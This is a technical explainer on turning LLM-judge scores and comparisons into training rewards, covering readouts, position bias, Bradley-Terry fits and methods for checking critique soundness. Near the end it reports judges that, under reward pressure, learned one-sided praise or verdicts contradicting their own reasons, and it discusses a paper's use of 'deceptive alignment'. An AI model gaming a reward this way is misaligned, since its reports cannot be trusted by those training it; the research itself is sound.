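### The most probable score or the mean

Just before the judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. The program can take the most probable score (the mode) or the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities (the mean).

Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5 the judge gives one answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5. It gives another answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 2. The mode is 4 for both. The means are

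0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2

If these two answers form a group, using the mode ties them and produces no update, while using the mean gives them advantages of +1 and −1. Sampling one score for each answer would rank them correctly 64% of the time and tie them the other 36%.

The probabilities of the scores need rescaling to add up to 1 if the judge might also write something else. Suppose it has a 50% probability of writing a 4, 30% of a 5 and 20% of some other word. Without rescaling, the weighted sum of the scores is 3.5, which is lower than either likely score. Dividing by 0.8, the total probability of the two scores, gives the correct mean of 4.375.

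*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two readouts using GPT-4o and three smaller judges. The judges scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two answers together, or just named the better one. They did each task with and without first writing a brief explanation. The test data were the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, each with a known preferred answer, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human labels were unanimous. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point.

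The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The comparisons overlap because they reuse the same four judges and two data sets, but some of the gains were large. When the judges scored each answer on its own without an explanation, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Most of the difference came from ties. The mode gave both answers the same score on 17% of the RewardBench pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% and 69% of the time. When the scores didn't tie, the simpler readouts were about as accurate as the mean. With the scale widened to 99 points, the mode still tied on 20% and 24% of pairs, presumably because judges prefer round numbers. Rounding the mean to a whole number worked much better on the wider scale, with ties on only 3% and 7%.

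Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried subtracting a penalty for the risk of a low score. In the example above, this lowers 4.4 to 4.09 and 3.2 to 2.44, which widens the gap between the answers. The penalty usually improved accuracy, but it raised average accuracy by less than a percentage point. Llama's average, for example, rose from 79.3% to 79.9%.

The mean helps GRPO mainly by breaking ties, but this is also its main danger, because the preferences it reveals in tied pairs are wrong more than a quarter of the time. If the whole group would otherwise have tied, dividing by the standard deviation gives those weak preferences the full weight of an update.

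### Reasoning before scoring

In the same experiments, asking for a brief explanation often made the judge less accurate. When judges scored single answers on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points using the mean of the judge's score distribution and 1.4 points using the mode. The explanation narrowed the range of likely scores. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench had a standard deviation of 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

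Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of writing a favourable critique and then giving a 4, and a 40% chance of writing an unfavourable one and then giving a 2. Before it writes anything, its score probabilities reflect both possibilities, and the mean score is 3.2. Once it has written the favourable critique, nearly all the probability is on 4. The mean and the mode are then almost the same, and neither reflects the 40% chance that the critique would have been unfavourable.

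Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which can answer directly or produce a longer chain of reasoning first. The models chose between two RewardBench answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Computation relative to no thinking |
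|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5 times |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5 times |

Thinking first also raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the responses was switched, from 83% to 91%. It did not make up for a lack of ability, since the smallest model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety even when it thought first.

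The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Jayarao and colleagues tested only comparisons, and reasoning often helped Wang, Zhang and Choi's smaller judges with comparisons too. On MT-Bench, the evaluation model Prometheus-2-7B scored 75.4% when it explained its choice of the better answer and 33.4% when it did not. Jayarao and colleagues also used the judge's written verdict rather than its probabilities, so reasoning could not hurt their results by removing the spread of probabilities. Their models were trained to reason at length, whereas Wang, Zhang and Choi prompted ordinary models for a short explanation, using one prompt for each task.

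Training a model on reasoning can make it a less consistent judge. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Its scores conflicted with its own comparisons for 59% of pairs, against 30% for the ordinary version. They suspect that training focused on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

An experiment that tested each type of reasoning with each type of readout would settle more of these questions. In the meantime, a developer can keep some of both benefits by sampling several critiques for each answer and averaging the scores. In the example above, averaging over many critiques would bring the score back to 3.2. Liu and colleagues' training study combined the two methods with less compute, by generating a single chain of reasoning and using the mean score after it as the reward.

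### Training a judge to respect the distance between scores

A reward that depends only on whether the judge matches the label ignores how far off a wrong score is. If the label is 5, a judge that writes 4 gets the same reward as one that writes 1. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, replace this with a reward based on the squared distance between the label and the judge's mean score:

reward = −(mean score − label)² + λ × log(probability of the label)

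The second term, which the weight λ controls, gives the judge some extra credit for putting probability on the exact label.

Using the mean score matters as much as squaring the distance. Suppose the label is 5 and two critiques both lead the judge to write 5. After the first critique, the judge assigns 90% probability to 5 and 10% to 4. After the second, it assigns 80% to 5 and 20% to 4. A reward based on the written score is the same for both critiques. The mean scores are 4.9 and 4.8, with squared errors of 0.01 and 0.04, so a reward based on the mean lets the judge learn to prefer the first critique.

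This reward depends on the judge's own probabilities, which change as it learns, so the ordinary reinforcement learning update would miss the direct effect of those changes on the reward. REAL's update uses reinforcement learning to make critiques with better rewards more likely, and adds a direct correction, as in supervised training, to move the final score towards the label.

Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's scores with reference scores on four benchmarks, using Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Their Mistral judge averaged 0.632 after supervised training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.641 with the exact-match reward and 0.634 with a squared-error reward on the written score. REAL raised it to 0.679, and a judge based on Qwen3-32B rose from 0.626 to 0.710. The gains for Mistral came from the three benchmarks that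 differed most from the training data. On the test set that matched the training data, REAL scored slightly below the exact-match method (0.932 against 0.937).

These experiments evaluated the judge but not a policy trained on its scores. The squared error also treats the raters' mean score as the right answer. If half of all raters would give an essay 1 and the other half 5, the score that minimises the squared error is 3, which no rater would give.

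### Comparing two answers in both orders

The standard protection against position bias in a pairwise judge is to ask it twice, swapping the order of the answers, and combine the results. The method of combining them makes a surprising difference.

Suppose the judge gives response A a 90% probability of being better than B when A comes first and 40% when B comes first. Taking a verdict from each call gives one vote for A and one for B, which most programs record as a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 65% and makes it the winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both methods with Llama-3.1-8B, which could choose either response or a tie. On RewardBench, averaging first raised the accuracy of the most probable verdict from 56.7% to 73.1%, so the strength of each preference carried information even when the two calls disagreed.

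If the program averages the two probabilities and then records a full win for A, it overstates A's slight lead in the example. Recording 0.65 of a win avoids this. When the judge picks whichever answer comes first, A's probability is near 1 in one order and near 0 in the other, so the average is close to 0.5, which correctly shows no preference.

Asking the judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. The ranking methods tested in *RankBuffer* instead use one order per pair, computed from the prompt, the training step and the identity of the answers. The order is effectively random but stays the same if the run is repeated.

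### Turning comparisons into rewards

The most direct choice of reward for GRPO is an answer's win rate against the rest of its group, which Liu and colleagues used in part of their study. For a group of G answers,

reward of answer i = (number of other answers that i beats) ÷ (G − 1)

When the judge ranks four answers in a clear order, their win rates give rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These values are the same whether the best answer is far better than the worst or only slightly better. A judge that scores answers separately would produce no update if it gave four wrong answers the same score. Win rates still produce an update when the judge ranks those answers. This helps the policy learn from hard prompts if some of the wrong answers really are better than others, but adds noise if they aren't.

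The Bradley-Terry model, the basis of the usual training objective for scalar reward models, offers another route. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score s and that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The program finds the scores that make the judge's verdicts most probable. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so one score can be set to 0. Suppose the judge prefers A to B in three of four calls and B to C in three of four. Each best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds, or 1.10. With B at 0, A scores 1.10 and C scores −1.10. The model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, although the judge never compared them.

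The fit is most useful when answers have faced different opponents. If every answer faces every other the same number of times, the fitted scores and the win rates put the answers in the same order. But suppose a new answer, D, meets only C and wins two calls out of four. Its win rate is 50%, the same as B's, even though B had to face A as well as C. Bradley-Terry gives D the same score as C, −1.10, because the two drew. When one answer wins every comparison, the fit has no best finite score for it, because raising its score always fits the results better. Programs prevent this by penalising extreme scores or adding a few imaginary draws.

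The main objection to comparisons is their number.

| Method | Judge calls for 8 answers | Judge calls for 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer once | 8 | 16 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 45 |
| Compare every pair in one order | 28 | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 56 | 240 |

Liu and colleagues found that, with groups of eight, training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as training with a judge that scored each answer on its own.

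*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) reduces the number of calls by running knockout tournaments within the group. According to *RankBuffer*, each group of eight answers goes through three tournaments with independently shuffled draws. A single tournament would be unreliable because the second-best answer has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and finishing with the same record as the worst. The chance of this happening in all three tournaments is 1 in 343.

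ArenaRL, another recent method, tries to make a single draw fairer. In the version that *RankBuffer* tested, the judge first compares each answer with one reference answer from the group. The program then uses the results to seed a knockout tournament, so that the strongest answers are kept apart in the early rounds. The number of comparisons grows in proportion to the size of the group, but the seeding depends heavily on the reference answer. If every other answer beats it, the seeding gives little information about which of them is best.

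### Cycles and conflicts between scores and comparisons

All these conversions assume that the answers can be ranked from best to worst. A judge's preferences may instead form a loop, even if the judge is careful. For example, A might be more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C more complete than A. A judge that gives weight to whichever difference stands out would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single set of scores can reproduce.

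Win rates are a safe way to set rewards when a judge's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each answer wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same reward. In a knockout tournament, the winner would depend on the draw. DPO trains on each pair separately, so the three preferences would pull the policy in conflicting directions.

In *TrustJudge*, GPT-4o's comparisons contained loops or contradictory ties in 24% of sets of five answers, and the small Llama-3.2-3B's did in 55%. Both rates were higher than Llama-3.1-70B's. GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale also conflicted with its comparisons for 28% of pairs.

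Most of the contradictions within sets involved ties. The procedure probably created many of these, because it recorded a tie whenever the judge's verdict changed with the order. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of each outcome over both orders before choosing one. The share of contradictory sets fell from 24% to 6% for GPT-4o and from 15.2% to 4.4% for Llama-3.1-70B.

One method asks the judge for a rating on a 100-point scale, takes the mean and converts it back to the original five-point scale. With Llama-3.1-70B, this reduced conflicts between scores and comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Taking the mean on the five-point scale reduced them to 17.1%, so most of the improvement came from the mean rather than the finer scale. Part of the improvement also comes from how conflicts are counted. Equal scores count as a conflict whenever the comparison picks a winner,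 and means are rarely equal. Breaking ties at random would also have removed about half of the conflicts caused by equal scores.

A small training test gives better evidence that the scores improved. The researchers used the old and new scores to choose preference pairs for DPO, then had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies with a standard baseline. With the new scores, the win rate rose from 20.9% to 24.2% for a Llama-3.1-8B policy and from 15.1% to 18.8% for a Qwen2.5-7B policy. Correcting for answer length reduced the gains to 1.4 and 1.7 points, so some of the benefit may have come from longer answers.

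*FairJudge* tries to remove conflicts between a judge's scores and its comparisons by training the judge. It rewards a comparison that agrees with the reference scores for the two answers, and the judge must declare a tie when those scores are equal. This makes the two more consistent, but on a coarse scale it can also teach the judge to ignore real differences. Two answers with a reference score of 4 may not be equally good, and a judge that correctly prefers one of them would lose its reward.

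## Checking whether the judge's reasons support its verdict

A program can correctly extract a verdict that the judge reached through bad reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10^12 metres. Answer A gives 6.62 hours, which is right. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and arrives at about five minutes. The researchers sampled two judgements of this pair from the same small model, and both preferred A. One identified the conversion error. The other called B's five minutes factually correct and preferred A largely because A used the standard rounded value for the speed of light.

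A reward based on the verdict treats the two judgements as equally good. To tell them apart, a developer has to ask about the critique, and there are three separate things to ask:

- Does the critique support the verdict? If everything in it were true, would the verdict follow?
- Is the critique true?
- Did the critique produce the verdict, or would the judge have made the same choice whatever it wrote?

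The reasons in the judgement that accepted the five-minute answer support its verdict, since every stated comparison favours A, but they are false on the most important point. The text doesn't show whether those reasons produced the verdict. A judge might pick the longer answer out of habit and then write a true and relevant critique in its favour. That critique would pass the other two checks, and the habit would keep distorting verdicts on other pairs.

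### Why a two-way choice hides bad reasons

A judge that compares two answers will be right half the time by guessing, whereas faulty working on a mathematics problem rarely leads to the right answer, because the problem may have thousands of possible answers. Suppose the judge finds the decisive difference in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It is then right on 70% of pairs, but 30 of those 70 points come from guesses, so 43% of its correct verdicts have no sound reason behind them. With 100 equally likely verdicts to choose from, guessing would add only 0.6 points, and fewer than 2% of its correct verdicts would be guesses.

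This matters most when a developer trains the judge itself. Suppose a GRPO group contains one correct verdict with sound reasoning, two that are correct by luck, and one that is wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so all three correct judgements get an advantage of +0.58. Training then reinforces every word of the lucky judgements as strongly as every word of the sound one. Developers who train models on mathematics often avoid this problem by removing multiple-choice questions or rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer, but a comparison of two answers can't be rewritten that way.

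In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues measured how often judges reach the correct verdict but give a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a public collection of answer pairs with human reviewers' preferences and reasons. The critique was flawed for 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those from RM-R1, a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the researchers rarely found a correct answer with invalid working.

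These rates count a critique as flawed if Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it had too little in common with the human one. A critique could therefore be counted as flawed for giving good reasons that the human reviewer hadn't mentioned. Gemini also assessed its own critiques, which may have lowered its rate of flawed critiques.

### Comparing a critique with a human one

Wang and colleagues chose this kind of comparison after a small test. They took 49 judgements of HelpSteer3 pairs, labelled each critique correct or incorrect by hand, and tried several ways of predicting those labels with a language model. One was to ask the model directly whether the critique was correct. The others extracted the points made in the judge's critique and the human's, then measured the overlap, using either every point or only the main ones. Overlap can be measured by precision, the share of the judge's points that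 match a human point, or by recall, the share of human points that the judge recovered. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Model doing the check | Asked directly | Overlap of all points (F1) | Overlap of main points (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 42 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 38 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 37 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

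With so few cases, each one changes the score by two percentage points. For a score of 42 out of 49, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 73% to 93%, which is too wide to show which measure of overlap is best. The results do suggest that smaller models are poor at assessing a critique unaided. But the comparison is uneven, because the overlap methods had a human critique of the same pair to work from and the models asked directly did not.

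The researchers chose GPT-5 mini and the F1 score for the main points. An early version that rewarded recall alone had taught the judge to write far too many points, since extra points can raise recall but never lower it. Even with F1, long training runs led the judge to repeat the same point, so the researchers told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

The judge's reward combines this check with the verdict:

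- −1 if the output format is invalid
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ × c if the verdict is right

Here c is 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A critique gets no reward if the verdict is wrong, because the researchers found that wrong verdicts almost always came with bad critiques. Removing this restriction made the judge less accurate.

With λ set to 0.5, the group with one well-reasoned correct verdict, two lucky ones and a wrong one gets rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0. The advantages become +1.15, +0.23, +0.23 and −1.61, so the sound critique now gets most of the positive advantage. When all four verdicts are right but only one critique matches the human's, that critique gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. These values are the same for any positive λ because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so choosing a small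 λ doesn't limit the bonus's effect. In these groups, overlap with the human critique alone determines the update, and the judge becomes less likely to write the other three critiques even though they led to correct verdicts.

Few preference datasets include human critiques, and Wang and colleagues had them for only 36,255 of their 164,062 training pairs. To cover the rest, they trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the combined reward from the prompt, the two answers and the judge's critique. When the verdict is right, the bonus is the amount, if any, by which MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1. MetaRM is built from the same model as the judge, but it is a scalar reward model, so it outputs only a score, with no reasons to inspect.

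A fixed MetaRM became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed during training. The researchers solved this by updating MetaRM at every step on the pairs with human critiques before using it on the others. With half the human critiques removed from HelpSteer3, this worked about as well as keeping them all. Giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques, and rewarding the rest for the verdict alone, did worse than ignoring the human critiques altogether.

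The gains in accuracy were modest. The paper reports that its 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 64.8% over seven benchmarks when trained with the critique bonus and 61.6% without it. However, the seven scores listed for the judge trained with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points, not 3.2. Several scalar reward models with about 8 billion parameters did better on the same benchmarks, and the best averaged 68.7%. Among larger models, a 32-billion-parameter judge did better than a 70-billion-parameter scalar model, averaging 73.0% against 71.8%, though these models also differed in their training data.

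The effect on policy training was clearer. Wang and colleagues trained one policy with the critique-trained judge and another with a verdict-only judge, for 100 steps each, then had four stronger models compare the policies' answers. The first policy won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and its answers were shorter.

### Matching reasons one at a time

A single similarity score doesn't show which reasons the judge missed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the comparison into smaller steps.

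The researchers used GPT-5 to split human reviewers' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into claims that each made one specific point. GPT-5 also discarded vague remarks such as "Response 2 is better", merged duplicates and dropped points on which reviewers contradicted each other. The researchers kept pairs with three to seven claims and checked 93 of the splits by hand. The judge under test had to list five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict.

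Another language model compared the two lists. It scored each pairing of a human reason with a judge's reason from 0 to 1, giving 0 if the judge's version was missing, contradictory or too general to locate the problem. Each reason could count in only one pair. Suppose there are three human reasons. A broad reason from the judge scores 1 against the first and 0.75 against the second, and a narrower one scores 0.5 against the first and 0 against the others. If reasons could be reused, the broad one would count twice, for a total of 1.75. When each can be used only once, the highest possible total is 1.25, which comes from pairing the broad reason with the second human reason and the narrower one with the first.

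Rationale consistency is this best total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all pairs:

rationale consistency = average of (best matching total ÷ number of human reasons)

The example scores 1.25 ÷ 3, or 0.42. The measure is a form of recall, so extra reasons from the judge don't lower the score. That is why the test fixed the number of reasons at five.

One of the test prompts asks for advertisements for "Tips", with the message that playing a game in advance relieves stress, and adds "count limit 100". The human reviewers preferred B and gave four reasons:

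1. A leaves out the product name.
2. A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement.
3. A exceeds 100 characters.
4. B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, recovered the points about the name, the length and the missing idea, and scored 3 out of 4. o3-mini recovered none. It praised B's emoji and gave B credit for saying its advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't count the characters in either answer.

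The fourth human reason counts against B, the winner. The judge, o3, gave the same reason as the reviewers, but that reason doesn't support the verdict. Rationale consistency measures how well a judge agrees with people about what is relevant, rather than whether its argument for the choice is sound.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. o3 and o3-mini had nearly the same verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on a second set of 207 creative-writing pairs with different reviewers. So the measure is fairly repeatable, although two matching models that agree can share the same mistakes.

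Wang and colleagues call o3-mini's pattern "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety the phrase usually means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Nothing in the experiments suggests that o3-mini was concealing anything.

#### Training on matched reasons

To train a judge, the researchers multiplied two rewards:

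reward = verdict reward × reasons reward

The verdict reward is 1 or 0. The reasons reward is average precision, which is higher when the judge lists the matching reasons first. At each position where a reason matches a human one, a program calculates the share of reasons up to and including that position that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. For example, if there are four human reasons and the judge lists two of them, in positions 1 and 3, the reward is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 0.42. If they are in positions 3 and 4, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4) ÷ 4 = 0.21.

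Multiplying is stricter than adding a bonus because a correct verdict earns 0, the same as a wrong one, if none of its reasons match the human ones. If it is the only correct verdict in its group, every reward in the group is 0 and the judge learns nothing from it.

The team trained two Qwen3 judges this way and compared them with judges trained on verdicts alone. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can judge correctly despite differences in style, and JudgeBench contains hard knowledge and reasoning questions.

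| Judge | RM-Bench, verdict only | RM-Bench, with reasons | JudgeBench, verdict only | JudgeBench, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |

They also used both versions of the larger judge to train a policy. On creative-writing prompts, the policy scored 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the verdict-only judge. On hard general prompts, it scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

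Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.25 to 0.21, whereas training on reasons raised it to 0.37. Under verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, because the judge could earn the same reward without checking.

The improvement in reasons carried over poorly to other material. On the creative-writing pairs, training raised rationale consistency only from 0.239 to 0.253. Part of the larger gain on HelpSteer3 may come from overlap between its training and validation pairs. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* reports that about 918 of the 1,553 validation pairs left after cleaning were exact copies of training pairs. These copies could inflate HelpSteer3 scores in any of these studies that did not remove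 them, but they would not affect the gains on RM-Bench or JudgeBench.

### When the human reasons are the wrong yardstick

The main objection to both methods is that they measure agreement with a person rather than correctness. A judge may get no credit for a valid reason that no reviewer mentioned. It may also get full credit for repeating a reviewer's mistake, because the matching model compares the judge's reasons with the reviewer's rather than with the answers.

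The advertisement example shows how easily this could happen. The prompt contains the instruction "count limit 100" with no unit. The reviewers took it to mean characters, and several of A's advertisements are longer than that. If the limit meant words, all of A's advertisements together would fit within it, and the complaint about length would be false. A judge that took the limit to mean words would lose credit for a reasonable interpretation.

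Sun and colleagues respond by dropping the human reasons. Their method, Decision Certificate Supervision (DeCert), treats a critique as an argument and scores it on three properties.

*Soundness* measures whether the critique is true. A model splits the critique into claims and checks whether the answers support each one and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion cannot score higher than the weakest claim it depends on.

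*Coverage* measures whether the critique addresses the important issues. Another model reads the two answers, but not the critique, and lists up to six such issues. A program then matches the critique's claims to the listed issues one-to-one, as in rationale consistency, but gives little credit for a claim that failed the soundness check.

*Decision support* measures whether the verdict follows from the critique. For science questions, the method gives correctness a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. It then counts anything the critique leaves open against the verdict. If the critique establishes only that A is more correct, 0.40 of the weight favours A and the other 0.60 could all favour B, so A's minimum margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. If the critique also shows that A followed the instructions better, the minimum margin rises to 0.65 − 0.35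 = +0.30, and the verdict for A holds however the two answers compare on completeness and clarity. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 turns these margins into scores of 0.40 and 0.65.

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so one very low score lowers the result considerably. The critique that accepted the five-minute light journey scored 1.00 for decision support, 0.50 for coverage and 0.23 for soundness, or 0.49 overall. The critique that found the error scored 0.98 overall.

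Sun and colleagues tested whether the three scores measure different things by planting faults in 2,000 judgements and counting how often each score fell noticeably.

| Planted fault | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key reasons removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

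Each check catches the fault it was designed for and misses most of the others, which is good evidence that we need separate tests for whether the judge's reasons are true and whether they support its verdict. The combined score also gave false alarms, falling after 16.5% of edits that added a real advantage of the losing answer and 20.5% of edits that added a true but irrelevant detail.

Coverage is the weakest of the three. When the researchers compared the model's list of important issues with issues that people had identified, the F1 score was only 0.288. They argue that a difference from the human list doesn't prove the model's list wrong. But there is also little evidence that the model's list is right, and the method uses it as the standard in place of a human one.

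DeCert uses the scores to build preference pairs of judgements for DPO. A correct verdict always ranks above a wrong one. When every judgement sampled for a comparison is correct, the one with the best critique becomes the preferred example and the one with the worst becomes the rejected example, provided their scores differ enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 preference pairs came from such cases, which verdict-only training can't learn from. Compared with verdict-only training on the same data, DeCert raised RM-Bench accuracy from 63.3% to 67.0% for a Llama judge and from 73.5% to 76.2% for a Qwen judge. The critiques also became more similar to human ones, although the method never used human reasons. This is some evidence that DeCert does more than reward critiques that score well with its own checkers.

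#### Learning what a good critique should mention

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep the human critiques but use them to teach a model what to look for. The model learns to read a prompt and two answers and list up to five points that a good critique should make. After that it can produce such a list for pairs that no person has reviewed. A second model labels each point as a match if the judge made it correctly, missing if the judge left it out, or incorrect if the judge contradicted it. With m matches, u missing points and e incorrect ones, the score is

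2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e)

A critique with two matches, one missing point and one incorrect point scores 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57. If the judge had missed the last point instead of getting it wrong, the score would be 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. Giving a different reason from the expected one counts as missing a point, so it lowers the score less than an incorrect point does. This answers only part of the objection, since a valid reason outside the list still earns nothing, and a judge that correctly contradicts a false point on the list would lose marks.

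Li and colleagues add the score, multiplied by a weight, to the reward for a correct verdict. They also trained judges with the two earlier methods, which gives a check on the original results. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B judge | Gemma3-12B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only (GRPO) | 65.93% | 67.44% |
| Matched reasons, product reward | 65.86% | 66.60% |
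| Critique similarity with MetaRM | 66.25% | 67.21% |
| EnGRICH | 69.22% | 70.32% |

Neither earlier method clearly beat training on verdicts alone. The method that matches reasons was at a disadvantage because it needs a human critique for every pair, so it trained on only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. It still came close to verdict-only training, which is a decent result with a fifth of the data. The MetaRM method trained on the full set, so its failure to improve reliably is stronger evidence against it. However, both results come from reruns by the developers of a competing method, who used different judges from those in the original studies.

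Only part of EnGRICH's gain comes from checking the critique. EnGRICH also trains the judge on groups in which every verdict is wrong, by showing it which points one of its critiques missed and letting it try again. The Gemma judge still averaged 68.2% with this step but without the critique score, so the score added about two points, close to the corrected figure for MetaRM in the original study. Policies trained with the EnGRICH judge also did best on three tests of instruction following and writing, beating verdict-only training by 2.2 to 3.3 points.

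### Giving credit where the judge chooses its criteria

All these methods reward or rank whole judgements rather than particular words. On subjective questions, the verdict depends largely on a few words near the start, where the judge chooses what to assess, such as originality, accuracy or brevity. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* uses the reasons people give to train those choices more directly.

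The method uses one model in two roles. As the student, it reads the prompt and two answers and writes a judgement. As the teacher, it reads the same material plus a reviewer's one- or two-sentence explanation. At each position in the student's judgement, a program compares the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student doesn't receive the explanation, so it has to learn to pick suitable criteria without it.

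In an analysis of 102 judgements, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the total difference between student and teacher. Much of the training signal therefore goes to the choice of criteria, without anyone having to mark those passages.

The researchers found that the explanation sometimes narrows these choices and sometimes widens them. When a reviewer had called an answer "difficult to read", the student spread its probability over several criteria, while the teacher put nearly all of it on "Readability". For one story-writing prompt, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83, but the reviewer had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

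Entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, separates the two cases:

entropy shift = student's entropy − teacher's entropy

If the student is split evenly between two words and the teacher is 99% sure of one, the shift is 0.69 − 0.06 = +0.63. If the student is 90% sure and the teacher is evenly split, the shift is 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.36. The method trains only on the 30% of tokens in each judgement with the lowest shift. It therefore discards many of the tokens at which the judge names a criterion and keeps those where the explanation made more words plausible. The researchers think that tokens where the explanation narrows the choice of words teach the judge to memorise a particular word, while tokens where it widens the choice teach the idea behind the word.

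The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. The table shows the average accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict only (Dr. GRPO) | 80.31% |
| All tokens | 80.17% |
| Random 30% of tokens | 79.55% |
| The 30% with the highest entropy shift | 79.23% |
| The 30% with the lowest entropy shift | 82.50% |

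Training on every token of the explanations was no better overall than training on the verdict alone, so the selection of tokens mattered. Selective training helped most on subjective material. Compared with verdict-only training, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions from 74.1% to 80.5% but lowered it on RewardBench 2's mathematics questions from 87.4% to 84.2%. This difference makes sense if the criterion for a mathematics answer is already obvious and the hard part is applying it.

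The method doesn't separately check whether the finished critique is true or supports the verdict. The objection to matching human reasons also partly applies, because a reviewer who names a poor criterion will steer the teacher towards it. Keeping several alternatives open reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

### Whether the critique produced the verdict

The third question is the hardest to answer from text. Asking for the critique before the verdict lets it influence the choice, but the judge may still ignore it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rewarded a judge for its reasons alone, and the judge learned to write reasons that matched the human ones and then give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. Judges rewarded only for their verdicts instead shifted towards praising one side. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judge often picks a winner first and justifies it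 afterwards.

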